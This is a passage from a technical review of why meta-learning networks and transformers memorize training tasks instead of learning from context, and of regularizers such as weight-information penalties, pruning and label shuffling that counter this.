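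The architecture affects how much of its ability to learn from context a network keeps. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fixed-label experiment with eight labelled images per sequence. A standard 12-layer transformer again improved early at learning from context, then got worse as it stored more labels. Two other networks kept more of this ability but were worse than the standard network at recalling stored labels. One applies the same four layers three times, and the other starts with four layers and gains copies of them during training.

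With very few tasks, a network may never go through a stage of learning from context. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes a small transformer trained on a fixed number of sets of artificial classes. With 16 sets, the network first learned from context and later relied on its weights. With two sets, it appeared to go straight to the memorized solution. In such a case, early stopping has no good version of the network to select.

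Memorization can also come first, even when the tasks are mutually exclusive. *On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) studies state space models, which read a sequence into a memory of fixed size. A gate controls how quickly earlier items fade from that memory. The task has P fixed inputs, each with a permanent label of +1 or −1. In every sequence, each label in the context is flipped with a small probability ε, and the correct answer is the label shown in the context. A model that recalls the permanent label is therefore right with probability 1 − ε, and it needs the context to get the remaining cases right.

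For a simplified model, they calculated how quickly the contribution of the context grows at the start of training, relative to that of the stored labels:

Pα² / ((1 − 2ε)(1 + α)²)

Here α is the share of the relevant example's signal that remains in memory when the query arrives. With 100 inputs and a flip probability of 0.1, the ratio is about 14 if half the signal remains, so the model starts by learning to use the context. If only 1% remains, the ratio is about 0.012, and memorization grows about 80 times faster. The data are the same in both cases, and only the initial strength of the gate differs. The model that starts by memorizing eventually learns to use the context, but this takes longer when less of the signal remains at the start of training.

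## Why training settles on ignoring the context

Gradient descent changes a network's weights only while the network makes errors. If the query input and the weights are enough to answer every training question, the errors can fall almost to zero before the network has learned to use the context. The weights that process the context then stay close to their initial values.

### How the gradient runs out

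A simplified conditional neural process shows the steps. Suppose its output is

output = m(x) + v·r,

where m(x) is a part computed from the query input alone, r is a single number in which the encoder summarizes the support set, and v is the weight that the decoder gives to r. With the squared error (y − output)² as the loss, the gradients are

- on v: −2 (y − output) · r
- on r, and through it on every weight of the encoder: −2 (y − output) · v

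At the start of training the error is large, but v is close to zero, so the encoder hardly changes. Because the encoder is untrained, r contains little usable information about the task, and the updates to v largely cancel out across tasks. Neither v nor the encoder can improve much until the other does, but the query part m(x) can improve from the first step. As m(x) approaches y, the factor (y − output), which appears in the gradients for both v and the encoder, goes to zero. v and the encoder then stop changing before either has learned anything useful.

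MAML also stalls, though by a different mechanism. Once the initial weights correctly predict the query labels in every training task, the outer loop has no error left to drive improvement in the adaptation step. Mutually exclusive tasks prevent this because no function m(x) of the input alone can fit them all, so the gradient persists until the network uses the context.

The same mechanism occurs outside meta-learning. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named it "gradient starvation" in an analysis of features that occur with different frequencies. The more frequent feature reduces the error first, which slows the learning of the rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with two classes of points in a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a network with 500 hidden units used both coordinates. When a small shift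 of the points removed the overlap, the network separated the classes by the horizontal coordinate alone, although the vertical one was still informative.

### Two inputs with the same signal

The smallest example has two inputs and two weights. Both inputs carry the same signal z, but at different scales: x₁ = 3z and x₂ = z. The right answer is z, and the model is

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (3w₁ + w₂)z.

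Any pair of weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits the data perfectly, including w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, which uses only the quieter input. Training on squared error from zero doesn't find that pair. Let e = 1 − 3w₁ − w₂ be the remaining error, and let z² average 1. The gradient is −6e for w₁ and −2e for w₂, so w₁ always moves three times as far as w₂. With a step size of 0.025, each step adds 0.15e to w₁ and 0.05e to w₂, which halves the error:

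| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.2625 | 0.0875 | 0.125 |
| Limit | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

After training, the larger input, x₁, contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 of the output, and x₂ contributes 0.1. If the inputs conflict at test time, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −1, the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, close to the 0.9 that x₁ would produce alone. Without x₁, the same training would have brought w₂ to 1, though more slowly. With x₁ present, the errors that move w₂ add up to only 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so w₂ can't exceed 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

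The two inputs in this example are equally informative because either one determines the answer. The result depends only on their scale, so calculating their information in bits could not have predicted it.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about robots. It analyses a linear policy with two kinds of input: factors that should determine the action, such as the instruction, and factors that should not, such as the camera viewpoint. If the weights start at zero, the first gradient on each weight is proportional to the covariance between its input and the correct action. Moving two groups of recordings t times further apart along one input makes that gradient about t times larger. The paper finds that in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories, images from different sources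 lie far apart while the instructions lie closer together. It suggests that this is why policies trained on the collection rely on the images.

Their calculation covers only the first step of training. The example above follows training to its end, where the effect is stronger. An input with three times the scale gets three times the weight, so it contributes nine times as much to the output. It is less certain that this applies to robots, because Xing and colleagues measured images and instructions with different pretrained models, and the features inside a robot policy may have other scales.

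The linear model understates the problem for many contexts because its quieter input is informative by itself. Some contexts are informative only in combination with the query input, as with the two coins whose faces had to be compared. Such a context has zero covariance with the answer, so the first gradient on it is zero however large its scale, and a network has to learn the combination before the context helps.

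### A race between memorizing and reading

How much a network learns to use its context therefore depends on how much error remains, and for how long. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, turned this into a quantitative prediction for a small transformer. They created K random items, each with a permanent label of +1 or −1. Every training sequence contained 100 labelled items followed by a copy of one of them without its label. The network could predict the missing label by copying it from the sequence or recalling it from its weights. Because the labels never changed, the tasks were not mutually exclusive.

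Their simplified model adds two separate contributions to the answer. A memorizing part receives only the final item. A reading part looks for the matching item in the sequence, and it has just two adjustable numbers: β sets how strongly it concentrates on the match, and w sets how much the label found there affects the answer. Early in training these change at the rates

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)
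dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β

N is the number of labelled items in the sequence, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1. The important quantity is c₁, the average probability that the memorizing part gives to the wrong label. It starts at about 1/2, and by the time it has fallen to 0.01, the reading part learns at roughly a fiftieth of its original speed. Nguyen and Reddy describe the loss as "explained away" by memorization. The two parts compete even though their contributions are added together.

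As in the linear example, the outcome depends on a sum over the whole of training. The network learns to read the sequence only if

N√(2π) e^(−β₀) < 2 ∫ c₁ dt,

where β₀ is the initial value of β and the integral runs over all of training. The left side is the time that the reading part would need if nothing were memorized, about 250 units for N = 100 and β₀ = 0. The right side is roughly how long memorization takes. When Nguyen and Reddy trained the memorizing part alone, this time grew in proportion to K^0.7, so ten times as many items took about five times as long.

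In the full transformer, the changeover came at about 10,000 items. With far fewer, the network memorized the labels and failed on new items. With far more, it learned to copy labels from the sequence. The memorizing part could still learn 50,000 labels, so the network switched because it learned to copy before it could finish memorizing, not because it ran out of capacity. Nguyen and Reddy don't rule out that limited capacity matters in other networks.

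The theory also predicts that the number of items needed for the changeover grows with sequence length N as N^1.43, because longer sequences make the match harder to find. The measured exponent was 1.41, which is strong support for a model with so few parts.

Another of their experiments shows that a very small signal can start the process. When labels are drawn at random, a sequence usually has slightly more of one label than the other, and the final item is slightly more likely to have the more common label. This weak correlation pushes w in the right direction before β has grown. When Nguyen and Reddy gave every sequence exactly 50 labels of each kind, many more runs failed to learn from the sequence.

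If the memorizing part can't learn every label, some errors never disappear, c₁ stays above zero, and in this model the network always learns to use the sequence eventually. For example, some items may be so rare that the network hardly ever encounters them, and they then account for most of the remaining loss.

### Two outcomes from the same data

On the pose problem, Yin and colleagues found that training ended in either complete memorization or successful adaptation to the labelled pictures. They attribute the difference to the shape of the loss and to the course of training, which varies with the random starting weights and order of the data.

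The memorizing solutions had the lower training error because a stored value can be exact, whereas inferring an object's reference orientation from 15 pictures is imprecise. Gibson and colleagues similarly point out that a network needs a shorter sequence to predict their Markov chains well if it only has to recognize a stored chain than if it has to estimate the transition frequencies afresh. Vanishing gradients alone don't explain the difference in training error, since a network that used the labelled pictures perfectly would have no error either. Training longer, or choosing the run with the lowest training error, would therefore favour memorization.

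The random seed can also determine how a run fails. In Rajendran and colleagues' Mini-ImageNet runs, it determined whether the failure was memorization or learner overfitting. Yin and colleagues' Omniglot results for TAML, a variant of MAML that discourages confident answers before adaptation, may show the same split. With one example per character, TAML's accuracy on the training tasks before adaptation averaged 68.9%, with a standard deviation of 43.1 points, which suggests that some runs memorized the labels and others didn't. Accuracy on new characters averaged 9.6% and varied by only 2.3 points, so the runs that had not memorized apparently did no better.

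Nguyen and Reddy's equations explain why such splits can be sharp. The time needed to learn to read the sequence depends exponentially on β₀, so lowering β₀ by 1 makes it 2.7 times as long. Near the changeover, a small difference in the starting weights decides whether the network learns to read the sequence before the training error nearly reaches zero. They trained about 250 networks with 9,666 items and different seeds, and most either learned to use the sequence fairly early or never did.

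A network that learns to use the sequence can later lose that ability. Once the part that reads the sequence answers correctly, little error remains to drive memorization, which slows by a factor of about e^(−w). At w = 5, memorization is about 150 times slower, but it continues. In the simplified model, the network keeps using the sequence unless training also penalizes large values of w. With such a penalty, w shrinks as the stored labels gradually make it unnecessary, and the ability to learn from the sequence disappears. This may explain the fading that Singh and colleagues observed, though Nguyen and Reddy caution that the effects of a penalty are hard to isolate in larger networks.

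### Which solution is simpler?

Researchers disagree about whether the memorizing solution is the more complex one. Yin and colleagues say it is, because a network that answers without the support set must hold the solutions to all the training tasks in its weights. They therefore expect those weights to contain more information. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu and colleagues) argues the opposite for robots, saying that a policy that acts on the camera view alone is simpler than one that also reads the instruction, because it ignores an input. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeats this argument and concludes that gradient descent is biased towards the vision-only policy when the part of the network that produces actions starts from random weights.

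The two sides consider different kinds of complexity. Yin and colleagues consider how much the network must store. They penalize information in the weights but exempt the weights that process the support set, so their comparison leaves out how hard it is to learn to use the context. The two robot papers consider the complexity of reading the instruction but not of storing which action belongs to which scene. They show mathematically that a vision-only policy loses little accuracy when the view almost determines the instruction. This result doesn't limit the size of that policy, which could read one input fewer and still be complex, for example if it had memorized a million kitchens.

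Suppose, purely for illustration, that a procedure for inferring an object's reference orientation from labelled pictures takes 10,000 bits of weights. Storing one object's reference orientation takes about 8.5 bits. Leaving aside the bits needed to recognize the objects, memorization is then the smaller solution for up to about 1,200 objects and the inference procedure is smaller beyond that, so both sides can be right, but for different numbers of tasks.

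Several results fit this account. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) compares training on 10 tasks with training on 100. The training loss fell in both cases, but the test loss rose with 10 tasks and fell steadily with 100. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* explains the shift to general strategies as a compromise between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is. A model of this compromise with only three fitted parameters closely predicted the outputs of transformers in three kinds of problem. According to Xing and colleagues, most of the robot datasets in Open X-Embodiment contain fewer than ten distinct tasks, so a model needs little capacity to store them.

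However, if tasks share their answers, the relevant number is how many separate answers the network must store, not how many tasks there are. Yin and colleagues' version of Omniglot has an enormous number of possible tasks, but MAML could memorize it because 1,200 permanent labels were enough to solve them all. Nguyen and Reddy's K also measures how much must be stored, since it counts items rather than the sequences that can be made from them.

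Whether a network memorizes depends on its starting point and the length of training, as well as on the number of tasks or items. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, raising β₀ by 1 cuts the number of items needed to shift the network from memorizing to using its context to about a quarter. A network that starts out better at finding matches can thus learn to use its context from data that another network would memorize. Gibson and colleagues found that the effect of longer training depends on two thresholds in the number of Markov chains. Below the lower one, their transformer memorized the chains without first learning the general method. Between the two, it learned the general method and later replaced it with memorized chains. The general phase lasted longer when the number of chains was closer to the upper threshold, becoming about four times as long when the remaining distance was halved.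 Above the upper threshold, the transformer appeared to keep the general method indefinitely. Since the memorizing transformer still used its context, these thresholds reflect the difficulty of storing tasks, not the difficulty of reading an additional input.

The number of stored answers can therefore reconcile the two claims about size, but training does not always reach the smaller solution first. In the pose problem with 50 objects, ordinary training often ended in memorization, while the same training with a penalty on stored information consistently ended in adaptation. Using the labelled pictures required less information in the penalized weights than memorizing did, but ordinary training did not favour solutions that stored less there.

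## Regularizers that limit what the weights and the input can supply

The most direct way to prevent task memorization would be to reward a network for a large I(Ŷ;C|X,θ), the information that its output takes from the context. Yin and colleagues ruled this out as intractable because it requires averaging the network's predictions for each query input over all the support sets that could accompany it. Instead, they limit how much information a prediction can draw from its other two sources, the query input and the weights. To keep its error low, the network then has to get the missing information from the support set. They call this meta-regularization.

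Several earlier methods instead restricted what a network can get from its support set, either by compressing the network's summary of that set or by reducing the number of weights that MAML adapts. These methods were designed for mutually exclusive tasks, which a network can't solve without the support set. When tasks are not mutually exclusive, making the support set harder to use makes the network more likely to ignore it.

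### A noisy bottleneck on the query input

One form of meta-regularization limits what the network receives from the query input x*. An encoder turns x* into a vector z* with random noise added, and the rest of the network gets z* in place of x*. For each training task, the loss is

−(1/K) Σ log q(y*|z*, φ, θ) + β KL(q(z*|x*, θ) ‖ r(z*)).

The sum is the ordinary prediction loss over the task's K query examples, and φ again stands for what the network has extracted from the support set. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between q(z*|x*, θ), the Gaussian from which the encoder draws z*, and r(z*), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength.

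The penalty is zero if z* is pure noise, unrelated to the picture. For z* to carry information about the picture, its mean must vary with the picture and its noise must shrink, and both changes raise the penalty. Suppose z* is a single number, its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and its mean varies between pictures just enough to keep the overall variance at 1. The average penalty is then log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, and z* can carry at most that much information about the picture.

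The justification for this loss is a chain of inequalities:

I(Ŷ;C|Z,θ) ≥ I(X;Ŷ|Z,θ) ≥ I(X;Ŷ|θ) − I(X;Z|θ)

The left side is what the support set contributes to the output once z* is known. The query input is related to the output only through z* and the support set, which comes from the same task, so any link between X and Ŷ that remains when Z is fixed must run through the support set. The last step holds because fixing Z reduces the information X and Ŷ share by at most the information Z carries about X. Accurate predictions keep I(X;Ŷ|θ) high and the penalty keeps I(X;Z|θ) low, so the support set has to contribute the difference.

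This reasoning does not rule out memorization if z* contains the answer. The encoder comes before the bottleneck, so it can recognize the object, apply the stored reference orientation and pass on only the resulting angle. I(X;Z|θ) is then about as large as I(X;Ŷ|θ), and the lower bound drops to zero. Yin and colleagues suspect that this happened in their pose experiments, where the bottleneck did not reliably prevent memorization. The outcome depended on the learning rate, and lower training loss was associated with higher error on new objects.

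Counting bits suggests that a different β would not have helped. A memorizing network's z* only has to encode the answer, which takes about 8.5 bits for an angle to the nearest degree. An adapting network's z* needs at least as many, because it must encode the object's apparent orientation with the same precision. In 5-way classification the answer takes only 2.3 bits. An adapting network needs more than that to match a picture with the right support picture, whatever the classes, so the penalty would favour the memorizing network.

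### A penalty on the information in the weights

The other form of meta-regularization targets the stored solutions. It replaces each penalized weight with a Gaussian distribution, whose mean and variance training adjusts, and draws new values from it at every training step. The loss for each task becomes

−(1/K) Σ log q(y*|x*, φ, θ, θ̃) + β KL(N(θ; θ_μ, θ_σ) ‖ N(0, I)).

Here θ denotes the penalized weights, with means θ_μ and variances θ_σ, and θ̃ denotes the weights that the network uses to adapt, which are not penalized. A weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 stores no information and adds nothing to the penalty. A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 3.3 bits.

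The KL term is an upper bound on the information that the weights θ hold about the training tasks. When Yin and colleagues split the expected loss into information terms, only the term for training data stored in the weights had a negative sign, so without a penalty, a network can reduce its loss by storing more.

With this penalty, an encoder no longer has an advantage in working out the answer itself and passing it on. To do so, it needs weights precise enough to store 50 reference orientations, and the penalty increases with that precision however short the output is. In the pose tests, networks with the weight penalty consistently learned to use the labelled pictures across different learning rates. Lower training loss also went with lower error on new objects, so training loss could be used to choose between runs.

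In CNP, the penalty covers the encoder that reduces each picture to 20 numbers, but not the networks that summarize the support set and produce the output. In MAML, it covers the layers between the image and an intermediate representation, but not the later layers, which the inner loop adapts. In principle, the exempt layers could store the reference orientations if the encoder's output identified the object. The penalty discourages this only because recognizing individual objects increases it.

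In the sine-wave problem, the penalized networks' first-layer weights attached to the amplitude list ended up close to zero. The networks could then no longer get the amplitude from the list and had to infer it from the labelled points.

### What the generalization bound covers

Yin and colleagues support the weight penalty with a PAC-Bayes bound. Theorems of this kind limit the error of a randomized model according to how far training has moved its weights from a distribution fixed in advance. For errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound is

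er ≤ (1/n) Σ êr_i + (√(1/(2(K−1))) + √(1/(2(n−1)))) · √(KL + ln(n(K+1)/δ)).

The left side is the expected error on a new task. On the right, êr_i is the measured error on training task i, n is the number of training tasks, K is the number of query examples in each, and KL is the same divergence as in the penalty. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new tasks exceeds the training error by at most an amount that grows with the information in the weights and shrinks with more tasks and more examples per task. Replacing the last square root with a linear approximation gives the penalized loss, so the penalty has a theoretical basis.

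However, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything about the pose experiment. With 50 objects, 15 query pictures each and δ = 0.05, the bound adds 0.90 even when KL is zero. The added amount reaches 1, the largest possible error, when KL is about 3 bits. If all 100 pictures of each object counted as query examples, it would reach 1 at about 32 bits. Storing the reference orientations takes 425 bits, more than ten times as many, and a convolutional encoder that does anything useful with images surely needs more than 32 bits too.

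The theorem also assumes a fixed rule for turning θ and a support set into adapted weights. In the experiments that rule included θ̃, which the networks learned from the same training tasks without any penalty, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the networks that Yin and colleagues trained. It applies only to new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. It also has no term for the use of the context, so it holds even for a network that gives the same answer to everything, with a KL of zero and a high training error. The bound is a reason to try the penalty, but experiments have to show that the penalty works.

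### Results with and without the weight penalty

The sine and pose results below are mean squared errors on new tasks, and the others are accuracies on new characters or photographs for models trained with fixed labels.

| Problem | Plain method | With weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sine waves, 5 examples, MAML | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Sine waves, 5 examples, CNP | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Object pose, MAML | 5.39 | 2.26 |
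| Object pose, CNP | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot, MAML | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot, MAML | 50.7% | 94.1% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-way 1-shot, MAML | 26.3% | 43.6% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-way 5-shot, MAML | 41.6% | 53.8% |

On the sine waves, the noisy bottleneck did about as well as the weight penalty, with errors of 0.17 for MAML and 0.10 for CNP. On the pose problem, the weight penalty also made MAML's results much more uniform, reducing the standard deviation over five runs from 1.31 to 0.09. This fits the observation that the penalized runs all converged to the same kind of solution. The predictions were still rough, since an error of 2.26 corresponds to a typical miss of about 54 degrees.

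In all four image classification experiments, the penalized networks' accuracy on their training tasks was at chance before adaptation and close to 100% after it, so they were using their support sets. On Mini-ImageNet, however, they beat the nearest-neighbour method by only 2.5 points with one example per class and 2.8 points with five. The penalty prevented memorization, but learning from 64 training classes to recognize new photographs remained difficult.

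Standard regularization of the whole network helped CNP much less on the pose problem. Weight decay left an error of 6.86, and Bayes-by-Backprop, which uses the same Gaussian weights and the same kind of KL penalty but applies them to every weight, left an error of 7.73. Exempting the layers that process the support set reduced the error to 2.89, so which weights are penalized evidently matters more than the form of the penalty. TAML, a variant of MAML, was no better than plain MAML on 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, with an accuracy of 26.1%.

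The error on new objects is a U-shaped function of β. The networks memorize when β is small, and when it is too large the weights can't hold enough information to process the pictures. Finding the values in between that lead to successful adaptation requires validation tasks with objects absent from training. Yin and colleagues searched powers of ten from 10⁻⁶ to 1 on the pose problem. They also tried the penalty on ordinary Omniglot tasks with reshuffled labels, where small values of β gave slightly better accuracy than plain MAML. Someone who doesn't know whether a set of tasks is mutually exclusive therefore risks little by adding a weak penalty.

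### How much of the gain came from a weak baseline

The MAML result on the pose problem is less impressive than it looks in the table, because the plain baseline used weight decay with a coefficient of 0.001. When Rajendran and colleagues removed the weight decay, the error fell to 3.74, which closes about half of the gap between the original baseline and the penalized version.

They also had difficulty reproducing the 2.26, although they used the published code and the settings that Yin and colleagues had recommended by email. They acknowledge that another setting, such as a learning rate, may have been wrong. Their own best MAML model added noise to the labels and set β to zero, which removes the KL penalty on the weights but still draws them at random.

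This, along with the error of 2.41 that Yao and colleagues obtained with plain MAML on the same kind of data, makes the pose problem weak evidence that MAML needs the penalty. The CNP result is stronger evidence for the penalty, which cut the error by about two thirds. Too much weight decay can't explain the plain CNP baseline's higher error, because adding weight decay improved that baseline.

The 75-point gain on Omniglot also depends on the baseline. With fixed labels, Yao and colleagues' plain MAML did about as well as Yin and colleagues' penalized networks. The penalty prevented memorization in a version of MAML that otherwise memorized the tasks, but other training settings can apparently prevent it too.

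### Pushing the tasks apart

A later regularizer works on the adapted weights. When MAML memorizes, it hardly changes its weights in the inner loop, so the adapted weights for different tasks stay close together. Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, reward the network for keeping them apart. For pairs of tasks i and j, they add to the loss

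λ [η − d(φ_i, φ_j) / d(g_i, g_j)],

where d is the Euclidean distance, φ_i and φ_j are the adapted weights, g_i and g_j represent the content of the two tasks, and λ and η are constants. Dividing by the distance between the tasks asks for a large separation only where the tasks themselves are very different. In spite of the title, the tasks do not become mutually exclusive in the sense used here. The labels stay the same, and a single function can still solve them all.

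On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot with fixed labels, this raised MAML's accuracy from 22.5% to 58.4%, with standard deviations of 16 and 14 points. Other values of λ and η gave between 24% and 42%. In the formula as printed, η is a constant that drops out of the gradient, so changing it should not affect training. Yet with the same λ, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 37.3% when η rose from 1 to 3. Unless the code differed from the formula, that drop is random variation and the 58.4% result is partly due to chance.

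Pan and colleagues also tested a recurrent network that, like CNP, reads the support set and produces a summary of it. Here they tried three penalties. One rewards any distance between the summaries of different tasks, another divides this distance by the distance between the tasks, and the last holds the ratio of the two at a target η. The results on Omniglot with one example per class were:

| Training | 5-way accuracy | 10-way accuracy |
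|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels, no penalty | 23% | 11% |
| Reward for distance | 41% | 12% |
| Reward for distance ratio | 45% | 10.6% |
| Fixed target for the ratio | 59% | 26% |
| Shuffled labels, no penalty | 45% | 32% |

With five classes, the fixed target did better than shuffling the labels, but with ten it did worse. Pan and colleagues chose the target that gave the highest test accuracy, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

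In the 5-way results, simply rewarding distance produced a higher ratio than the fixed target did (3.2 against 2.0) but much lower accuracy. A weakness of the idea is that the summaries can differ without affecting the output. A network could multiply every summary by ten, which would increase the reward, and still ignore them all when it answers. Restricting the weights and the query input avoids this problem, because the network then lacks the information to answer without its support set.

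### Pruning the weights that hold memorized tasks

Another approach removes the stored solutions by force. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation*, delete some of MAML's weights before the inner loop, so that the rest must adapt to make up for the loss. Each weight θ_j gets the score

|θ_j · ∂L_query/∂θ_j|,

which estimates how much the query loss would change if that weight were zero. Ordinary pruning removes the weights with the lowest scores in order to preserve accuracy. This method removes those with the highest scores, on the assumption that they hold most of what the network has memorized about the task.

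For every training task, the full network first adapts as usual and produces a gradient for the outer loop. The program then makes several pruned copies, adapts each on the same support set and adds their gradients. With three copies of a small convolutional network, this tripled the training time per task, from 0.136 to 0.407 seconds. A faster version uses only the gradient of the network with the highest query loss and takes about as long as plain MAML.

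With one example per class and a small convolutional network, a simplified MAML with ordinary image augmentation classified 54.0% of bird photographs correctly. Adding the regularizer of Yin and colleagues raised this to 56.1%, and pruning raised it to 58.2%. On Mini-ImageNet the figures were 44.4%, 44.6% and 46.0%. However, plain MAML scored 43.5% on Mini-ImageNet in these experiments, far above the 26% to 33% it reached in other experiments with fixed labels. The labels were therefore probably reshuffled, which would make the tasks mutually exclusive.

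Most of these gains must therefore come from something other than preventing task memorization. Pruning also improved prototypical networks, which can't make predictions without their support set, from 55.2% to 63.0% on the bird photographs. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the varied gradients from the pruned copies, which reduce learner overfitting.

They also tested a network trained on fixed labels. It was right 28% of the time before adaptation, compared with 20% for random guessing, which indicates a mild form of memorization. When labels change between tasks, accuracy starts at chance, jumps after a single inner step and barely improves afterwards. They argue that this shows memorization persists, but the network can only have made that jump by using the support set. MAML trains for fast adaptation, which isn't task memorization as Yin and colleagues define it.

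### Penalizing the complexity of what remains to be learned

More recent work has returned to complexity penalties with a different aim. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization*, divide a model into a shared feature extractor and a small "head" that learns each new task from its features. They choose the extractor for which the hardest training task needs the simplest head. Under their assumptions, the error on a new task with n examples falls roughly as

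(n/ln n)^(−β* + O(1/(ln m)^γ)),

where m is the number of examples per training task, β* is the best achievable rate and γ is a positive constant. More training data thus makes later learning faster, a pattern that earlier theory had not explained.

This criterion alone would not prevent task memorization and could even reward it. An extractor that had memorized the 50 training objects could output the angle itself, and the head would only have to copy it. Such a head is as simple as possible, but it would be useless for a new object. The theorem excludes this case by limiting the complexity of the extractors and requiring the training tasks to be representative of all tasks. Fukuchi and colleagues note that finding a concrete family of extractors that meets their conditions is an open problem.

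Their experiments use a simpler penalty, on the spectral norm of the model's weights, which is the most a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. They trained MAML, prototypical networks and a related method on Mini-ImageNet, then fine-tuned the networks on CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs. The penalty reduced the test error for a given number of fine-tuning examples. This shows that complexity penalties remain useful in meta-learning, but the experiments don't test whether such penalties prevent task memorization.

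### Which weights to restrict in a transformer

In transformers, too, the effect of a penalty depends on where it applies. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) describes networks that first learn to use their context and later lose the ability. Weight decay largely prevented this when applied only to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to store most of the memorized labels, but not when applied only to the attention layers, which move information between positions. Very strong weight decay made the ability fade again and also impaired recall of the stored labels, much as too large a β does in meta-regularization.

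A penalty in the wrong place can do harm, as in the model of Nguyen and Reddy, where penalizing w, the influence of the label found in the context, makes the ability to use the context fade. With a penalty of strength λ, w eventually settles where

w e^w = c₃/λ,

and c₃ shrinks as the network memorizes more of the data. When c₃ is ten times λ, w is about 1.75. When c₃ has fallen to a tenth of λ, w is only about 0.09, and the context hardly matters any more.

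A more drastic method erases stored information at regular intervals. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on artificial sentences to tell whether a word was a noun or an adjective. The model could infer the class from the word's position or store it in the word's embedding, the list of learned numbers that represents the word. With ordinary training, the model soon learned to classify words with new, random embeddings, but then lost this ability. When the researchers replaced all the embeddings with random ones every 1,000 steps, the model learned to use position and classified new words almost perfectly.

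But such a model also can't remember anything useful about individual words. Anand and colleagues therefore stopped the resets after an initial period. The model then memorized common words and still used the sentence for rare and new ones. Weight decay, the remedy from *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, did not preserve the ability to handle new words in this experiment.

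They also adapted the method to GPT-2, a pretrained language model from 2019. At each fine-tuning step, they gave about 10% of the words in the text random embeddings, then restored the original ones. After 2,000 steps, the model was much better at completing logical arguments about unfamiliar words, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same text brought little improvement.

A tenth of the words in the artificial sentences could be either a noun or an adjective, so a model that relied on stored classes alone could be right at most 95% of the time. When Anand and colleagues removed this ambiguity, no solution that used the sentence emerged.

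## Changing the labels so that tasks conflict

Anand and colleagues' sentences contained ambiguous words, so no model that relied on memorized answers could reach zero error. Few-shot classification benchmarks produce the same effect on a much larger scale by giving the classes new labels in every task.

### Why shuffled labels prevent memorization

In the usual version of 5-way Mini-ImageNet, the training program draws five classes for each task and numbers them from 1 to 5 in random order. The same photograph of a dog may be labeled 2 in one task and 5 in the next. Each photograph is equally likely to get any of the five labels, so a network that receives only the query is right 20% of the time, even if it has memorized every training photograph. The support set shows which numbering applies, and so provides log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information about each answer.

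The training tasks are then mutually exclusive, so neither MAML nor CNP can reach a low training error without using the support set.

Label shuffling was already the default in benchmarks when Rajendran and colleagues recognized it as a form of data augmentation. They extended it to problems without classes and called the general method meta-augmentation.

### One random key for the whole task

For each episode, the training program draws a random key ε and replaces every label y, in the support set and the query set alike, with

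y′ = g(ε, y).

Rajendran and colleagues compare relabeling to encrypting the labels with a key. The inputs stay the same. In classification the key is a permutation of the class numbers, and in regression it can be a number added to all the labels. The network receives only encrypted labels, so it has to work out the key from the support inputs and their labels before it can answer the query.

Ordinary data augmentation changes the inputs and keeps the labels. A rotated picture of a cat still has the label "cat", so the picture determines the label as well as before and H(Y|X) does not change. Rajendran and colleagues call such augmentations CE-preserving (CE stands for conditional entropy) and those that raise H(Y|X) CE-increasing. Rotated pictures can help a network recognize its training objects from more angles, but they don't prevent it from memorizing the objects' labels. Some researchers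 treat each rotation as a new task, which adds tasks but no conflicts, because each rotated picture still has one permanent label.

The support set and the queries must share the key. If every label had its own random key, H(Y|X) would rise by the same amount, but the context would still be useless because the support labels would give no information about the query's key. I(Y;C|X), the information that the context adds, has to rise. A reviewer makes a similar point in one of the reviews that NeurIPS published with the paper, asking what would happen if labels were random instead of permuted and concluding that higher conditional entropy doesn't seem sufficient for generalization.

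### How much uncertainty the key adds

Rajendran and colleagues prove that if ε is independent of X and Y, and the function that turns (ε, x, y) into (x, y′) is one-to-one, then

H(Y′|X) = H(Y|X) + H(ε).

Under the one-to-one condition, each pair (x, y′) can come from only one combination of key ε, input x and original label y, so its probability is p(ε)·p(x, y). Averaging log₂(1/p) gives H(X,Y′) = H(ε) + H(X,Y), and subtracting H(X) from both sides gives the theorem.

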